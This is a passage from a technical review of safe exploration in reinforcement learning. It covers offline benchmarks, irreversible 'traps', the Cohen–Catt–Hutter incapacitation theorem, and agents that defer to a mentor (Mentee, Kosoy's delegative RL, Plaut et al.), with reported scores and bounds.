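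It is less clear that adaptation during use produced the good scores. Without its memory, NEUBAY's average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL walkers, and it rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on another set of walking tasks. The robots ran in the same environments that had produced their data, so there may have been little left to learn during a walk. Memory was essential in the mazes, where the average fell to 1.3 without it.

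*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* reports that PSPO, another algorithm without an uncertainty penalty, scored highest on 13 of 18 D4RL datasets and averaged 91.2, against 88.2 for the next-best method. PSPO draws models at random, giving more weight to those that agree with its current value estimates. The paper calls the method pessimism-free, but PSPO includes a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour. Removing this penalty lowered the scores in every reported comparison, by 5% to 79%. PSPO's results are therefore evidence against uncertainty penalties, but not against staying close to the data. Its policy depends only on the present state, so it does not adapt during use.

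All these benchmarks measure return, which can hide a catastrophe. In their paper on adaptive priors, Ni and colleagues object that such tests rarely measure whether a policy improves through later interaction. They propose adding up returns over several episodes in environments that may differ from the original. This would measure learning better, but it could still reward recklessness. An agent that crashes in its first episode, scoring 0, and then scores 1 in each of the next 19 would average 0.95, while a careful agent that scores 0.9 every time would average less. The crash lowers only the first episode's score because the simulator starts the next episode with an undamaged robot.

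### Mistakes that end the learning

Experimenting is harder to justify without a reset. Suppose the bad version of the unrecorded arm ends the game on the first pull and leaves the agent with nothing. Then even an agent that averages over its models should try the arm only if the chance that the arm is good exceeds 56%, instead of 6%.

A *trap* is a state from which an agent can never make up the reward it has lost. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 at every step, while $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't guarantee a good result. Pessimism doesn't help, because both actions have a worst case of 0. Choosing by coin toss leads to the trap half the time.

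Many guarantees for learning algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or that the agent starts over after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to learn in sufficiently general environments with such restarts eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a related result for a much larger class of environments. They call an agent strongly *asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1,

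$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\ \to\ 0$$

in every environment $\mu$ whose probabilities a program can compute. $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the agent's expected discounted reward after the history $h_{<t}$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the most that any policy could get from there. An agent in a trap satisfies this condition, because no policy could do better from inside it.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability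 to act to become unable to destroy itself.

The reason is that an asymptotically optimal agent can never permanently give up any sequence of actions. Suppose it did. Its observations would be compatible with an environment in which trying that sequence once more brings maximal reward forever. In that environment the agent would remain suboptimal, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The twins that restrain Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent are the reverse of these imaginary environments, because they predict zero reward after an unprecedented event.

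Exploring less often only delays an agent's ruin. If each experiment carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 of them, however many years apart they are. But the theorem doesn't specify when ruin will happen, and it applies only to agents guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment. A designer can avoid its conclusion by giving up that guarantee, as designers of pessimistic agents do.

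### Letting someone else go first

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to hand over control for that period. Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. These guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't bound the chance of a disaster during learning.

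Kosoy's algorithm comes with a bound on the total loss. It begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and an *advisor*. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least a small probability of taking an optimal action in every state. The algorithm works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it.
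2. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses that remain plausible. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the algorithm lets the advisor act instead.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards hypotheses whose probability has become too low.

In the two-action example, the hypotheses predict different actions by the advisor, so the agent delegates its first move. If the advisor chooses $a$, the agent can rule out the environment in which $a$ is fatal, and it never needs to delegate again. Delegating forever would also be safe but might earn little reward, because an advisor that avoids traps can still choose badly among harmless actions.

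The agent plans roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. The bound on the share of return it loses is proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Extending the horizon from 100 steps to a million therefore cuts the bound on the loss by a factor of ten and allows about ten times as many delegations.

The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses $N$, at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, so it is useful only when $N$ is small. With 1,000 hypotheses, and ignoring other factors, it is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about $10^{18}$ steps. The result covers only finite sets of states and actions, and the designer must tune the algorithm to the horizon in advance.

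Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make catastrophe itself the measure of success. If $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before, the agent tries to maximise

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

The chances of avoiding catastrophe multiply across steps instead of averaging out, so an agent with a 99.9% chance at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent can't learn these probabilities from experience, since it would see only whether a catastrophe had occurred. Its only feedback comes from asking what the mentor would do.

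Plaut and colleagues first prove that in general an algorithm must either ask a mentor for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, if every new situation is unrelated to the earlier ones, the mentor's past answers give no guidance. The paper's positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under the conditions of that result, the rate of asking approaches zero as the number of steps grows, and so does any amount by which the algorithm's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below the mentor's.

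The basic rule in Plaut and colleagues' later paper on irreversible dynamics is that the agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when its state is close to those of earlier relevant queries and asks for help otherwise. Because the agent asks about unfamiliar states instead of avoiding them, it can learn to handle more situations. Like Geo-IQL's penalty, however, the rule depends on a distance measure that captures the differences that matter, and the agent won't ask for help if a dangerous state looks close to familiar ones. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it is weak if the mentor has a 10% chance of disaster.

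### Pessimism before deployment, exploration after it

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow, and many developers instead use *offline-to-online* learning, in which they train a policy on a fixed dataset and then let it continue learning in use. A pessimistic first stage can prevent the worst early errors, but it can also make later improvement harder. Ni and colleagues warn in their adaptive-priors paper that if offline training gives an action almost no probability, the agent may rarely try it again, even when later experience would show that it works. They accept that some pessimism may still be necessary, and argue that an adaptive policy can remain risk-averse.

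The right amount of pessimism depends on what the agent encounters after deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that give different weights to predicted return and low uncertainty. In its opening experiment, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, while the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. This fits the snow example, in which a penalty based on familiarity made the vehicle brake hard.

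The paper's algorithm, HiP3, therefore keeps a pool of policies and lets a second learner pick one at each step. The second learner favours policies that have earned high rewards in similar states, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried there. After 100,000 steps of online learning, the average scores on 12 datasets were:

| Algorithm | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
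| MBPO, trained online from scratch | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL, a variant of CQL | 65.7 | 44.3 |

Cal-QL's pessimistic start hurt its performance on average, but not when the data was good. On the unchanged walking task with a mixture of mediocre and expert records, Cal-QL scored 109.6, compared with 79.3 for HiP3 and 51.4 for MBPO.

HiP3 restrains exploration only by limiting its starting choices to the pool. Before online learning begins, it runs the candidate policies on the new task, including the optimistic ones, and keeps the best. A version that ranks them from recorded data instead averaged 78.4 on four of the changed tasks, compared with 82.1 for the original, so designers can avoid the risk of these trial runs with a modest loss in performance. Both versions still explore during online learning, and the paper acknowledges that performance drops at the start of that stage. Its convergence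 proof covers the offline optimisation, not the harm done while the agent learns.
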